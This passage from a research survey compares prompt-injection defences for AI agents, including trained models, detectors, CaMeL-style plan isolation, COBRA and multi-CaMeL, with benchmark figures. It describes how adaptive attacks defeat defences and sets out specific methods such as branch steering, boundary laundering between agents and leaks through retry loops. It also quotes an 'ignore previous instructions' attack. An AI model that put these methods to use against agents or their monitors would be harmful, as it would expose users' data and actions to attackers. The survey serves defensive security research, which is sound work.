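| Filtering with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three; 71% for PIGuard |
| Running a hidden check | Data Sentinel, MELON | Above 80% for Data Sentinel; 76% or 95% for MELON |

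Data Sentinel's figure is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker wanted it to perform, so it isn't quite comparable with the others.

The Meta SecAlign result weakens the case for training the most. Its developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96% with adaptive attacks in the same kind of environment.

MELON did little better. Zhu and colleagues had measured an average attack success rate of 1.27% with Llama 3.3 70B. Using the same model, Nasr and colleagues reached 76% when the attacker didn't know how MELON works and 95% when the attacker did. Most of the missed attacks that Zhu and colleagues had studied needed no tool call, but the new attacks led to harmful tool calls, which MELON is supposed to catch. Later, He and colleagues measured a success rate of 82% against MELON with Gemini, which suggests that the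 result wasn't peculiar to one model or one team.

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers. In the scenarios they used to compare people with automated search, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in every scenario.

A 95% success rate here describes what a determined attacker could achieve after a long search, not the share of injections on the internet that would work. Nasr and colleagues deliberately didn't study how hard each defence was to break, and in the detector tests they gave the attacker the detector's confidence scores, which an outsider might never see. These defences therefore can't be treated as guarantees, but the study gives little evidence of how far they would slow down an attacker with less time or information. The researchers consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks,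 but found that combining several detectors didn't stop their own attacks.

Other kinds of training may still work, even though these trained models failed. In image recognition research, models trained on a fixed collection of attacks also kept failing against new ones, and searching for new attacks on the model throughout its training worked better. Guo and colleagues did something close to this in *IH-Challenge*, and cut human attackers' success rate by about two-thirds, to 11.7%. That is still far above 1%, and Nasr and colleagues didn't test that model.

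Defences that limit an agent's actions have so far held up better in the few adaptive tests available. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against written rules, on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, and an attack written for Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. The adaptive test used only one handwritten attack on a weak agent, and the researchers' company, LaunchSafe, builds products on the same approach. But *AutoDojo* reports a similar result, with its revised attacks succeeding only 7.7% of the time against Progent on GPT-4o mini.

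### Four designs on one small model

Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test setup, so their figures can't show which defence is better. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, compared four designs on a single model, Llama 3.1 8B. Their agent has to summarise a web page while holding a fake secret token, which it may send to only one trusted address. The page contains text meant to make the agent leak the token. An attack counts as successful only if the agent also does not leak the token when it reads a clean version of the page.

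The first design puts the instructions and the page together. The second, channel separation, puts the page in its own input slot. The third uses SecAlign, which trains the model to ignore instructions in that slot. The fourth is modelled on CaMeL and splits the work between a planner, which calls the tools without receiving the page, and a reader, which receives the page but has no access to the token. This version leaves out CaMeL's tags and interpreter.

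| Design | Leaks with reworded attacks (80 runs) | Leaks with a second set of attacks (30 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| No separation | 21.2% | 0% |
| Channel separation | 38.8% | 6.7% |
| SecAlign | 32.5% | 16.7% |
| Planner-reader split | 0% | 0% |

SecAlign worked as intended against a standard "ignore previous instructions" attack. When Rahman and Kim tried it, the ordinary model obeyed in all 20 runs and SecAlign in none. This protection didn't carry over to the reworded attacks. SecAlign's developers had trained it to handle text, though, not to guard a secret while using tools.

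Rahman and Kim advise against ranking the first three designs, though the table may seem to show that separation and training made matters worse. Each figure comes from a single batch of runs, and results vary between batches. In another of their experiments, the same setup produced 64 leaks in 160 runs the first time and 51 in a rerun. The rates differ by eight percentage points, but Rahman and Kim report a swing of about 13 points, which is the difference in the number of leaks. The comparison does support the large gap between the planner-reader split and everything else.

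Much of that gap comes from the design of the test. A reader that never has the token can't leak it, so the zero is almost true by definition. Rahman and Kim also warn that their test probably overstates the split's benefit, because the agent takes only one step. A real agent often has to change its plan after reading something, which is hard for a planner that can't see the page. In this test the plan was always to summarise the page. The split produced a good summary for nine out of ten clean pages. For its performance against plainly worded attacks, the paper reports no leaks in 100 runs in one place but mentions one slip in another.

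The rest of the study used other models, chiefly GPT-4o, and offers some evidence for both sides of the dispute. GPT-4o leaked nothing in 200 runs with plainly worded attacks. When Rahman and Kim reworded the same demand, it leaked 40% of the time, with rates for individual wordings ranging from 0% to 100%. For one group of five wordings, the average was 52%, and an attacker who tried three of them had a 96% chance of at least one success. Three independent attempts at 52% would have given 89%, so varying the wording helped the attacker more than repeating it would have. But the 13 wordings they then built around new ideas all failed, in 130 runs.

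Other results favour detection, at least as one layer of defence. A separate GPT-4o mini detector flagged all 80 reworded attack pages it checked and none of the clean ones, although its instructions described the kind of attack to look for. In 48 valid runs on the ChatGPT product, the agent never leaked the token, while the model available to developers leaked it up to 100% of the time with some of the same attacks. Rahman and Kim couldn't see what caused the difference, which might have been a filter, stricter instructions or a different model.

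Adding a rule to GPT-4o's instructions is also hard to rely on as a defence, because its effect can depend on a few words. A ban on sending the token "in any form" cut leaks from 31.9% to zero, but leaks rose to 48.8% when the rule instead listed specific forbidden actions without a catch-all phrase.

### Automated attacks on undefended agents

Automated attacks are more dangerous to some models than others. In June 2026, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr examined this in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. They chose five user tasks and four injection tasks from each of AgentDojo's four suites, making 80 pairs. The agents had no added defence, so their only protection was whatever the developer had trained into the model.

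The researchers compared two methods of searching for injections that work, one that uses the target model's internal weights and one that needs only its responses. They ran each search four times and tried every resulting injection six times. The second method worked better, so keeping a model's weights secret may not protect it. That method's best average success rate was 45.2% against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but only 4.7% against GPT-5.

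When the researchers searched for one injection that would work across many tasks, the average success rate for GPT-5 was 4.7%, and at least one run succeeded on 30% of the pairs. When they tailored each injection to a single pair, the average was almost the same, at 4.5%, but the successes fell on only about 14% of the pairs. If all 24 runs on a pair had been independent, a 4.7% success rate would have broken more than two-thirds of the pairs. Instead, most pairs withstood every run, while a minority were repeatedly vulnerable. Knowing which tasks are in that minority would be more useful to a company deploying an agent than knowing the average.

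The result most favourable to defenders is that injections developed on one model rarely worked on other companies' models. Injections developed on Qwen3-4B worked less than 2% of the time against GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though the researchers had picked cases where the injections worked on Qwen. The highest rate among the other companies' models was 7.7%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attacker may therefore need to practise on the target model, which costs money and gives the provider a chance to notice. But the researchers tested transfer only for the method that uses internal weights, which was the weaker of the two.

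GPT-5 also tended to ask the user for more details before acting, which stopped some attacks. The injections meant to work across many tasks never succeeded against it in the Travel suite, which the researchers had left out of the search.

These results depended heavily on the attacking model. The success rate against GPT-5 for injections meant for many tasks was 0.4% when GPT-5 mini wrote them and 4.7% when GPT-5 wrote them.

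### Newer models and stronger attackers

Most of the models in these studies are now old. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested more recent ones at Google DeepMind in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They report that fixed attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025, and that even human attackers now rarely succeed against some of the newest. They therefore attacked with a group of 16 AI agents, which made up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios.

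The attacker's goal in each scenario was a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task. This tests whether a model obeys text in a tool result, separately from whether it recognises danger. The researchers switched off the protections that Google normally places around Gemini. Each figure in the table is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked.

| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 attempts |
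|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94% | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon is far more resistant to prompt injection than its predecessors, which shows that models can improve. Attacks on the three open models succeeded almost every time, even though these models do well on general tests of ability, so a company can't assume that a capable new model is also robust.

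The table also shows how quickly a robustness score can go out of date. The same model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, looked fairly strong against attacks from Gemini 3.6 Flash but weak against those from Gemini 4 Argon. More attempts also helped the attacker. Argon's attacks on itself had broken 34% of the scenarios by the end, but they would have broken only about 26% if they had kept succeeding at the rate of the first 150 attempts. With only 100 scenarios, some of that gap could be chance, but it is what one would expect from an attacker that learns as it goes.

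These percentages probably overstate the risk of serious harm, since a model might refuse to send money to a stranger even if it would make a pointless but harmless tool call. Kurakin and colleagues reply that an attacker could combine several harmless-looking steps into a harmful action. They conclude that developers shouldn't rely on training alone.

None of these studies ran such an attacker against the current models from OpenAI or Anthropic. There is also little evidence on how well layered defences work. In a smaller experiment, Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's outside protections switched on, making at most 25 attempts at each of 80 AgentDojo cases. They succeeded in six cases (7.5%). That is far below the 99% in the table, but the experiment also used harmful goals, fewer attempts and a weaker attacker, so it is unclear how much of the difference came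 from the added layers.

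## What plan isolation does and does not guarantee

Attackers who kept trying got past most trained models and detectors. Repeated attempts don't weaken plan isolation in the same way, because the plan is fixed in advance and no wording in a note or web page can add a step to it. This guarantee is called control-flow integrity, but it doesn't protect the values used in the plan, such as the address in the errand for Bob.

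### Staying within the plan

Control-flow integrity also allows untrusted data to determine which branch of a plan runs. If a user asks an agent to accept a meeting when the calendar is free and decline it otherwise, the plan contains both replies, and the calendar's contents determine which one is sent. An attacker who can edit the calendar can therefore choose the reply, but can't make the agent take any other action. Peters-Gill and colleagues use a second term, "CaMeL-secure", for a system that has control-flow integrity and also enforces a security policy on every tool call.

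Garby and colleagues give an idea of how much the fixed plan achieves by itself. They sorted the 144 attack cases in AgentDojo's Banking suite by whether the plan for the user's task would contain the calls the attacker needs. In 97 cases it wouldn't, for example when the user wants a summary of recent transactions and the attacker wants a payment. In the other 47, the plan would already contain calls the attacker could use. When the researchers ran these 47 cases on two models using CaMeL without policies, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded in only 3 of 282 runs. An attacker who designed injections around the plan would probably do better.

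Even the first type isn't completely safe, because a permissive plan gives little protection. One user task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two cases, the privileged model wrote a program to carry out the file's instructions with a branch for each tool, so whoever wrote the file could call any of those tools. Both attacks succeeded even though the agent followed its plan.

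A branch can also leak information even when every value in the tool call is harmless. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes a plan that asks the quarantined model a question and sends an outsider 1 or 0, depending on the answer. Both numbers come from the plan, so the message passes a check on its tags. But if the quarantined model can see the user's private notes, an injection can make its answer depend on them, and the outsider learns something about the notes. CaMeL's strict mode is meant to close this leak, but Dongol models only the normal mode and leaves strict mode for later work.

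### Text that only the user reads

Like MELON, plan isolation does not stop attacks that only change the text the user reads. Suppose the user asks for a summary of an email, and an instruction hidden in the email makes the quarantined model leave out a warning. The agent still reads the email, summarises it and displays the result, as planned. A policy on who may read the data would allow this, because the user may read their own email. A policy against displaying untrusted text would block every summary.

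Garby and colleagues found signs of this problem in the results of several systems. In one of AgentDojo's Travel cases, the benchmark counts the attack as successful if certain text appears in the agent's answer, so quoting the hotel reviews word for word is enough. This case was one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation and the only failure of Tacit, a system that uses a programming language's type checker to restrict the code an agent writes. FIDES's designers had already excluded the same case as outside the scope of their policies. Garby and colleagues think this overlap between systems points to a general limit of information-flow defences. That seems right, though matching text is a crude way to tell whether anyone was misled.

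Tags can help a little here by recording that the summary came from an outside email. The application could then tell the user, who would still have to judge whether the summary is true. Dongol points out that displaying an answer can also leak information if it makes the application load an image from the attacker's server.

### The LLMbda calculus

The CaMeL paper argued for the system's security from its design and left a formal proof for later. In February 2026, Garby and colleagues introduced the LLMbda calculus, a very small programming language for agents that provides a foundation for such proofs. A program in it can prompt a model, start a separate copy of a conversation, clear a conversation, and run code that the model writes. Every value has a label for how secret and how trustworthy it is, and every step of the program passes the labels on.

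Their main theorem concerns noninterference, a standard idea in computer security. It is defined for an observer who can see only values with certain labels. A program has noninterference if inputs that look the same to that observer always produce results that also look the same to that observer. For secrecy, this means that changing a secret can't change any public output, and for integrity, that changing untrusted data can't change any output labelled as trusted.

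Two features of agents complicate this. Models respond at random, so the theorem has to compare probabilities and not single results. An agent may also never finish, or may stop because a check blocked it. Let μ give the probability of each result the observer could see from the first input, and ν the same for the second. If the agent sometimes fails to finish, these probabilities add up to less than 1. The theorem guarantees that a single set of probabilities ω exists such that

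μ ≤ ω and ν ≤ ω for every result, and the total of ω is at most 1.

If the agent always finishes on both inputs, this forces μ and ν to be equal. Otherwise they can differ, but the statistical distance between them (half the sum of the absolute differences over all results) is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. With failure rates of 10% and 20%, the distance can't exceed 0.15. An agent that often fails to finish can therefore still leak some information.

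The proof uses a second way of running any program, which skips a computation as soon as its label becomes one the observer can't see. This version behaves identically on both inputs because it never uses the data that differs between them. It also finishes at least as often as the real program, so its probabilities can serve as ω.

The theorem covers every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code, and it assumes nothing about what the model writes. FIDES's designers proved noninterference for one particular agent loop. Garby and colleagues checked their proofs with the proof assistant Lean, and their theorems describe the actual program that calls the model.

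### Gaps in CaMeL's tracking

Comparing CaMeL with a proved system exposed several faults in CaMeL's interpreter. CaMeL updates a variable's tags only when the program assigns it a new value. If a secret condition makes the program skip an assignment, the variable keeps its old public tag, even though its value now reveals whether the condition was true. Researchers have known about this problem since the 1970s. LLMbda avoids it by stopping the program when code that depends on a secret tries to change something public.

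Another leak comes from CaMeL's retry loop, which runs outside the part that tracks tags. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit, and repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret. Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text made CaMeL treat the value as trusted.

These faults are in one implementation, and developers can fix them. But anyone who uses CaMeL depends on that code, and the faults show that mistakes in a few lines can easily break the guarantee of a sound design.

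### When an agent has to trust something

Strict labels would make many ordinary tasks impossible. For example, if a user asks an agent to pay a friend using the account details on the friend's website, the agent has to put untrusted data in the payment. LLMbda therefore has an instruction called "endorse", which relabels an untrusted value as trusted. Relabelling is least risky when the value comes from a short list, as with the yes-or-no answers in FIDES.

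Endorsement gives up part of the integrity guarantee, but a second theorem shows that it preserves the secrecy guarantee. Secrets still can't affect public outputs, whatever untrusted data the attacker supplies and however the program relabels it, except through the small leak from runs that don't finish.

Garby and colleagues used the language to build an agent, Randori, and ran it on AgentDojo's Banking suite. Randori tests its code on an invented bank account until it works, then runs it on the real one, because error messages from real data would make its next attempt untrusted. Across three models and 1,296 attacked runs, two attacks succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to read a file and pay whoever was named in it, the attacker had replaced the file, and Randori's plan had endorsed the contents.

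With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the user tasks when there was no attack, compared with 67% for CaMeL without policies and 37.5% for CaMeL with them. With only 16 tasks, the gap between the first two figures is too small to show which system is better. The security results also show little difference between the systems, since attacks succeeded in only 5 of 622 runs against CaMeL without policies. The proof is therefore a better reason to prefer LLMbda than the test results are.

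The proof holds only if whoever writes the tools labels every data source correctly and checks labels before every sensitive action. The theorems also treat all data sources as part of the program, which simplifies how a real agent deals with outside services. The language does not prevent a careless planner from endorsing everything.

### PlanTERS

Noninterference can also be too strict about secrecy. For example, a user may want her assistant to send her availability to anyone who emails a meeting request. The reply a stranger receives then depends on her private data, so the assistant violates noninterference even though it is doing what she asked. Developers can write a rule for what a task may release, but each task needs its own rule.

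Dongol's framework, PlanTERS (November 2026), instead compares the real agent with a hypothetical reference agent that has the same plan and restrictions, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if, whenever an attacker can send it something that reveals which of two values a secret has, the attacker could also have told those two values apart by sending something to the reference agent.

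In the meeting example, an injected instruction to send the calendar produces the same reply as a genuine request would. An injected instruction to include a password-reset code gives the attacker something extra, because the reference agent would never send one.

The main result, the fence theorem, concerns an agent that permanently loses certain tools when it first reads untrusted content. If the lost tools include every tool an injection could call, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan. Dongol proved this in Isabelle/HOL, another proof assistant, with AI help writing the proofs.

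The agent must give up its email tool before it reads an untrusted message. If it does so only afterwards, an injection can act in between and send out data that the agent remembers from an earlier session. The rule also makes the agent less useful. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, so even an agent that refuses every action is relatively secure. Similarly, an agent that loses its email tool when it opens the meeting notes can never send Bob his document, but this doesn't count as a failure because the reference agent can't send it either.

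Dongol reached verdicts on 25 small example agents, including these:

| Example agent | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Gives up the sending tool before reading any email | Secure |
| The user approves the next message, whatever it says | Leaks |
| The user approves the exact message | Secure, unless the attacker can see when messages are sent |
| Marks untrusted text and asks the model not to obey it | Leaks, unless the model always respects the marking |
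| Two models, without tags | Leaks |
| Two models, with tags like CaMeL's | Secure, but also blocks the honest reply |
| Two models, with tags, and a plan that branches on an untrusted answer | Leaks |

The second verdict is a warning for anyone designing confirmation messages. If the user approves a tool rather than a specific call, an injection can use up the approval before the agent makes the intended call.

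The fence theorem applies under narrow conditions. Each injection has to be a single tool call, and the model's decision to obey can't depend on a secret or on how earlier requests fared. Dongol also lists seven assumptions about the software around the agent:

- A trusted program carries out the plan.
- The model can reach tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor that enforces the restrictions.
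- Untrusted text reaches the model only after the monitor has allowed the agent to read it.
- Refused requests have no effect that the attacker can see.
- The attacker can't see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps.
- A new session erases everything the model kept from untrusted content.
- The attacker can't write to any source that the agent treats as trusted.

Memory that persists between sessions violates the sixth assumption, and an agent's trust in a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders violates the last. The framework also does not cover teams of agents, mistakes by the planner, or tools whose replies depend on what the agent asks, such as search engines. Agents that choose each action as they go don't fit the framework, because they have no fixed plan to give the reference agent.

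PlanTERS deals only with leaks, so it does not cover an injection that makes an agent delete files without revealing anything. The swapped address in the errand for Bob would also count as secure under its definition, because the reference agent would read the same false notes and send the document to the same place, so the injection adds no leak. Relative security measures the harm that comes from a model obeying instructions, but a false fact in a file can do harm even when the file contains no instructions.

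### Planning for a screen nobody has seen

The agents described so far call tools with clear names, such as one for sending email. Computer-use agents work with a mouse and keyboard instead, and normally check the screen before every action. Plan isolation seems a poor fit for them because the planner has no access to the screen.

In January 2026, Foerster and colleagues showed in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that plan isolation can work for computer use. Their privileged model writes one complete program from the user's request, with branches for what the screen might show. A quarantined vision model gives the program information about the screen, such as where a button is. The privileged model's instructions require the program to get a description of the screen and check it against the expected state before acting. If the check fails, the program moves to a fallback.

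These plans averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, and about half of their steps were fallbacks that a given run never used. They are much longer than the plans CaMeL writes for AgentDojo.

Foerster and colleagues tested the system on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without isolation, the isolated version solved 31 on the first attempt and 62 (57%) within five attempts.

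The reported 19% improvement for UI-TARS, a small open model, compares three attempts with isolation to one attempt without it. On the 339 tasks that OSWorld can score automatically, UI-TARS alone solved 60 in one attempt. With isolation, it solved 51 on the first attempt and 77 within three. The improvement therefore comes from the extra attempts, though the results still show that planning blind is possible.

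### Branch steering

These branches give attackers more decisions to manipulate. In a branch steering attack, a misleading screen, which doesn't have to contain any instructions, causes the vision model to give a false answer. That answer sends the agent down a branch that the plan allows but the user wouldn't want.

Foerster and colleagues give the example of cookie notices. Almost every plan for a web task includes a step that looks for a cookie notice and closes it. If an advertisement looks like one, the agent clicks on it and arrives at the attacker's website. The step recurs on each new site, so the attack can also happen on a later page.

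CaMeL's answer to attacks on values is a policy for each tool, but a policy for clicking has little to check. A click at given coordinates might open a tab or transfer money. Foerster and colleagues therefore tried redundancy, meaning a second opinion on each answer the vision model gives:

- The first check compares the answer with the page's underlying structure, which often identifies advertisements. It caught the fake notice in a simple type of advertisement but missed it in a type that lets advertisers supply their own page code.
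- The second check gives the screenshot and the answer to a model from a different company. This model struggled to tell fake cookie notices from real ones without also stopping harmless tasks.

A separate attack slightly changed the pixels of an advertisement, which made the vision model choose the wrong link and give a plausible reason for it. This got past even the strictest version of the second check. The demonstration covered one website and one small vision model, so it shows that the check can fail but not how often.

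Isolation still limits what a misleading screen can do. The attacker can use only actions that the plan contains, and serious ones usually take several steps. One false answer is enough to get a notice closed, but redirecting a bank transfer might take several consistent ones. The attacker would also have to predict the plan fairly well. Foerster and colleagues think attackers could realistically do this, because different planners tend to approach the same task in similar ways.

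### COBRA

Some of the same researchers proposed a stronger answer in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, October 2026). The paper starts from a second property, data-flow integrity, which an agent has if untrusted data can't influence which branch the agent takes or set the important values in its actions.

COBRA enforces a looser rule. Untrusted data can still select a branch or supply a value, but the outcome has to stay within limits that the planner set for that branch before the agent saw anything. The limits cover which websites the agent may contact, which tools it may call and what values it may send. They accumulate in nested branches and expire when the agent leaves the branch.

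COBRA checks the messages that leave the computer against these limits, because a click has no clear meaning but the web request it triggers usually does. Suppose the user wants an item only if it costs at most $50. A false price on the page might lead the agent to take the purchase branch, but COBRA can block the order if the request itself contains a price of $80.

COBRA's check is more precise when the user has approved a list of the website's operations. With a list, COBRA can allow posting a comment and forbid adding a new access key. Without one, it can only allow or forbid the whole site. On WASP, an existing benchmark of attacks on web agents, 14 of the 19 attacks that COBRA could in principle detect from the request succeeded without the lists, and none succeeded with them. Websites rarely publish these lists, so the researchers built a tool that drafts them automatically. Its unedited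 drafts covered every operation needed in 18 of 25 website tasks.

Zingrillo and colleagues also built their own benchmark, STEER-Bench, which has 101 tasks and 199 attack cases. No attack succeeded against COBRA, but 87.6% did when they switched off the protection each case was meant to test. On the cases other agents could run, attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against the January system. COBRA kept 97% of the January system's performance on harmless tasks.

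The benchmark favours COBRA because it counts an attack as successful only if the harmful action breaks the limits in force at that point. If the planner set those limits too loosely, the benchmark would not count the harm. The 89.5% figure is more informative because it shows how little a fixed plan helps when an attack is designed to use the plan's branches.

On four benchmarks by other researchers, COBRA blocked all 1,259 attacks within its threat model. Of these, 1,210 came from one benchmark about malicious tool descriptions. Another 53 attacks fell outside the threat model, and the fixed plan still stopped 30 of them.

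The researchers are clear about what COBRA can't check:

- **Values that appear only on the screen.** If the order contains an item number and no price, COBRA has to read the price from the page, where an advertisement could imitate it.
- **The meaning of free text.** A polite comment and an offensive one can use the same operation on the same site.
- **What a server does with a valid request.** A compromised server can do harm after receiving exactly the call that an honest one would get.
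- **Actions that bypass web requests and tool calls.** A mail program may send messages by another protocol, and a desktop program can write straight to the disk.

### Secure agents, insecure team

Developers increasingly split work among several agents, with a coordinator that calls specialised agents as if they were tools. Each specialised agent treats the coordinator as its user. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that such a team isn't secure even if every agent in it runs CaMeL.

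In their demonstration, the user asks for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. One agent reads the database, the coordinator has its quarantined model write the summary, and a third agent sends it. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database. The first two agents correctly treat it as data, and their planners never see it. The coordinator then pastes the summary into its request to the third agent. That agent's privileged model treats the whole request as coming from its user, so it writes a plan with an extra step that emails the applicants' details to the attacker.

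Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted by passing from one agent to another. None of the three agents broke its own rules, since each followed a plan based on a request it treated as trusted.

They also prove that the problem is general. The proof assumes that a user can ask any agent to call a tool and then use the result in a second call, which is true of nearly every useful agent. If a team has at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, then at least one request will let that data shape an agent's plan. The agent with the tool can put the result into a request to an agent below it, or return the result to an agent above it, which can then include it in a new request. The proof does not show that most requests are dangerous.

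The repair, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents two parts. One is a plain-language message, which the receiving agent's planner reads. The other is a set of named values that the planner can use but never see. For example, the coordinator might write "send the provided content to the recipient" and pass the summary as a named value. The interpreter refuses any message that depends on a tool's output, so the separation doesn't rely on the coordinator following the rules. The values keep their tags when they pass between agents, so a policy can still check them at the receiving agent.

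To test this, the researchers adapted AgentDojo into MultiAgentDojo, which divides each suite's tools among two to four specialised agents under a coordinator. They ran 949 attack cases on each of five models:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
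| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average attack success rate | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that succeeded against separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. Only about nine succeeded, all against two older models, so the fall in the success rate from 0.2% to zero is weak evidence by itself. The attacks also came from a benchmark for single agents, and an attacker who targeted the boundary would probably succeed more often. The demonstration and the proof are stronger evidence for the repair than the averages.

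Multi-CaMeL restores control-flow integrity for the team, but it has the same limits as CaMeL in a single agent. Untrusted data can still determine which planned branch runs, including which agent the coordinator calls next. The researchers ran all their tests without policies, so nothing would have stopped an attacker from swapping an address. Their interpreter also inherits CaMeL's fault with skipped assignments, so a message that depends on untrusted data could be treated as one that doesn't. The guarantee applies only to teams arranged as a tree, in which each agent takes requests from only one other agent. Agents that share a memory or write to each other freely would need a different design.

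## What plan isolation costs and who writes its rules

Plan isolation makes an agent less useful because the planner has to choose a course of action before the agent reads the data. It also requires people to write the policies that protect the values in a plan, and to respond when a policy blocks a call that the user may have wanted.

### Tasks whose next step depends on the data

If a user tells an agent to do what an email asks, a planner that can't read the email can't plan the task, because the steps are only in the email. Following those steps means letting the email's author choose the agent's actions. A better planner wouldn't help, because someone first has to decide whether to trust the email.

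Other tasks depend on the data without requiring the agent to follow instructions in it. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of reading an email and adding a meeting to the calendar if the email requests one. A plan with a branch for each case can handle this, so the difficulty is mostly in planning. Computer use is similar, since Foerster and colleagues narrowed the gap in completed tasks by engineering better plans and tools. But nobody has a principled way to tell which tasks of this kind an agent can do safely, and Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem in the area.

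Some designs let the planner see more without exposing it to text from outsiders. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) hides only the parts of a web page that outsiders control. The agent can then filter a shop's stock for pink shirts by itself, and needs the quarantined model only for text such as customer reviews. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) extends this to the whole desktop, using a list of trusted websites and email contacts that the user writes once.

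When a task depends on instructions in an email, the agent has to ask the user before following them. Prudentia, a Microsoft agent built on FIDES and described in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, can ask the user to endorse the email, which means vouching for its contents. If the email is a to-do list with ten items that each need a consequential tool call, the user can endorse it once instead of approving ten calls separately.

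Asking the user once is less tiring but riskier. If an attacker has slipped an eleventh item into the list, the user's single approval covers that too. With separate approvals, the user would have seen each action.

### Plans that can change along the way

Some systems have an agent plan in advance but let it adapt the plan within limits. In *IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model draws a graph of its tool calls before it reads any data. The graph shows which results feed into which later calls. As the agent runs, it fills in missing arguments and may add calls that only read something, but not calls that change anything.

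An and colleagues argue that extra lookups are safe even if an injection prompts them. They also think users should avoid asking an agent to pay whatever bills are on a to-do list, because an injected instruction then looks like part of the user's request. That advice is sound, but it rules out many useful tasks.

An agent can leak data just by opening a web page whose address contains the data, so the argument about lookups is too optimistic. In tests by Xu and colleagues, injections of this kind succeeded in 69 of 168 runs against IPIGuard, compared with 85 against an undefended agent and none against CaMeL.

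Some injections try to change a planned call, for example by replacing the account number in a payment. To counter them, IPIGuard prompts the agent to make a separate call for any instruction it finds in the data. IPIGuard doesn't run that call, but returns a fake message reporting success. The agent can then fill in the real payment as if it had already dealt with the instruction. This defence depends on the model keeping the injected payment separate from the real one.

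Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *DRIFT* that nobody can write complete rules in advance for an agent that learns as it works, so fixed rules will either miss attacks or block useful actions. In their system, a model first plans the expected sequence of calls and writes a checklist for the arguments, for example, that a flight must go from Paris to London. If the agent later departs from the sequence, the system automatically allows calls that only read something, while a language model judges whether calls that write or send something fit the user's request. Another component removes conflicting instructions from tool results before they enter the agent's memory. With GPT-4o mini, DRIFT cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 30.7% to 1.4% and completed more harmless tasks than CaMeL.

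Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let a model write the rules but use ordinary code to control how they change. In their example, the user asks the agent to carry out the actions in an email from Alice headed "TODOs for the week":

1. From the request alone, the model writes a policy that allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes a wider policy that also allows reading messages and posting to Slack, and this change needs approval.
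3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model then narrows the policy to allow posts to that account only, which needs no approval.
4. One of the recent messages contains an order to forward the inbox. Even if this fools the model into proposing a rule that allows it, the change would widen the policy, so it needs approval too.

A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether a change widens the policy. A new policy takes effect automatically only if every tool call it allows is already allowed under the current policy.

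With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though it approved every widening automatically. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the policy changes were widenings, so the reviewer had few to consider. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that an injection in a tool result may cause Progent to loosen its own policy. The solver refers such changes to the approver, which helps only if the approver sometimes refuses them.

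### Fifteen models writing their own defences

In all three systems, as in CaMeL, the agent's own model writes part of the defence. A study by Xu and colleagues, published in November 2026, tested whether small models can be trusted with this, using 15 open models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. Each model filled every role in each defence and ran 929 attack cases from AgentDojo, for a total of 13,935 attacked runs per defence. The study also tested the researchers' own system, CapLite, in which the model writes no permissions.

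| Defence | Successful attacks | Attack success rate | Benign utility | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 16.66% | 59.4% | 28.0k |
| Progent | 676 | 4.85% | 43.8% | 63.4k |
| IPIGuard | 435 | 3.12% | 40.1% | 60.5k |
| DRIFT | 214 | 1.54% | 35.7% | 28.1k |
| CaMeL | 20 | 0.14% | 24.9% | 93.7k |
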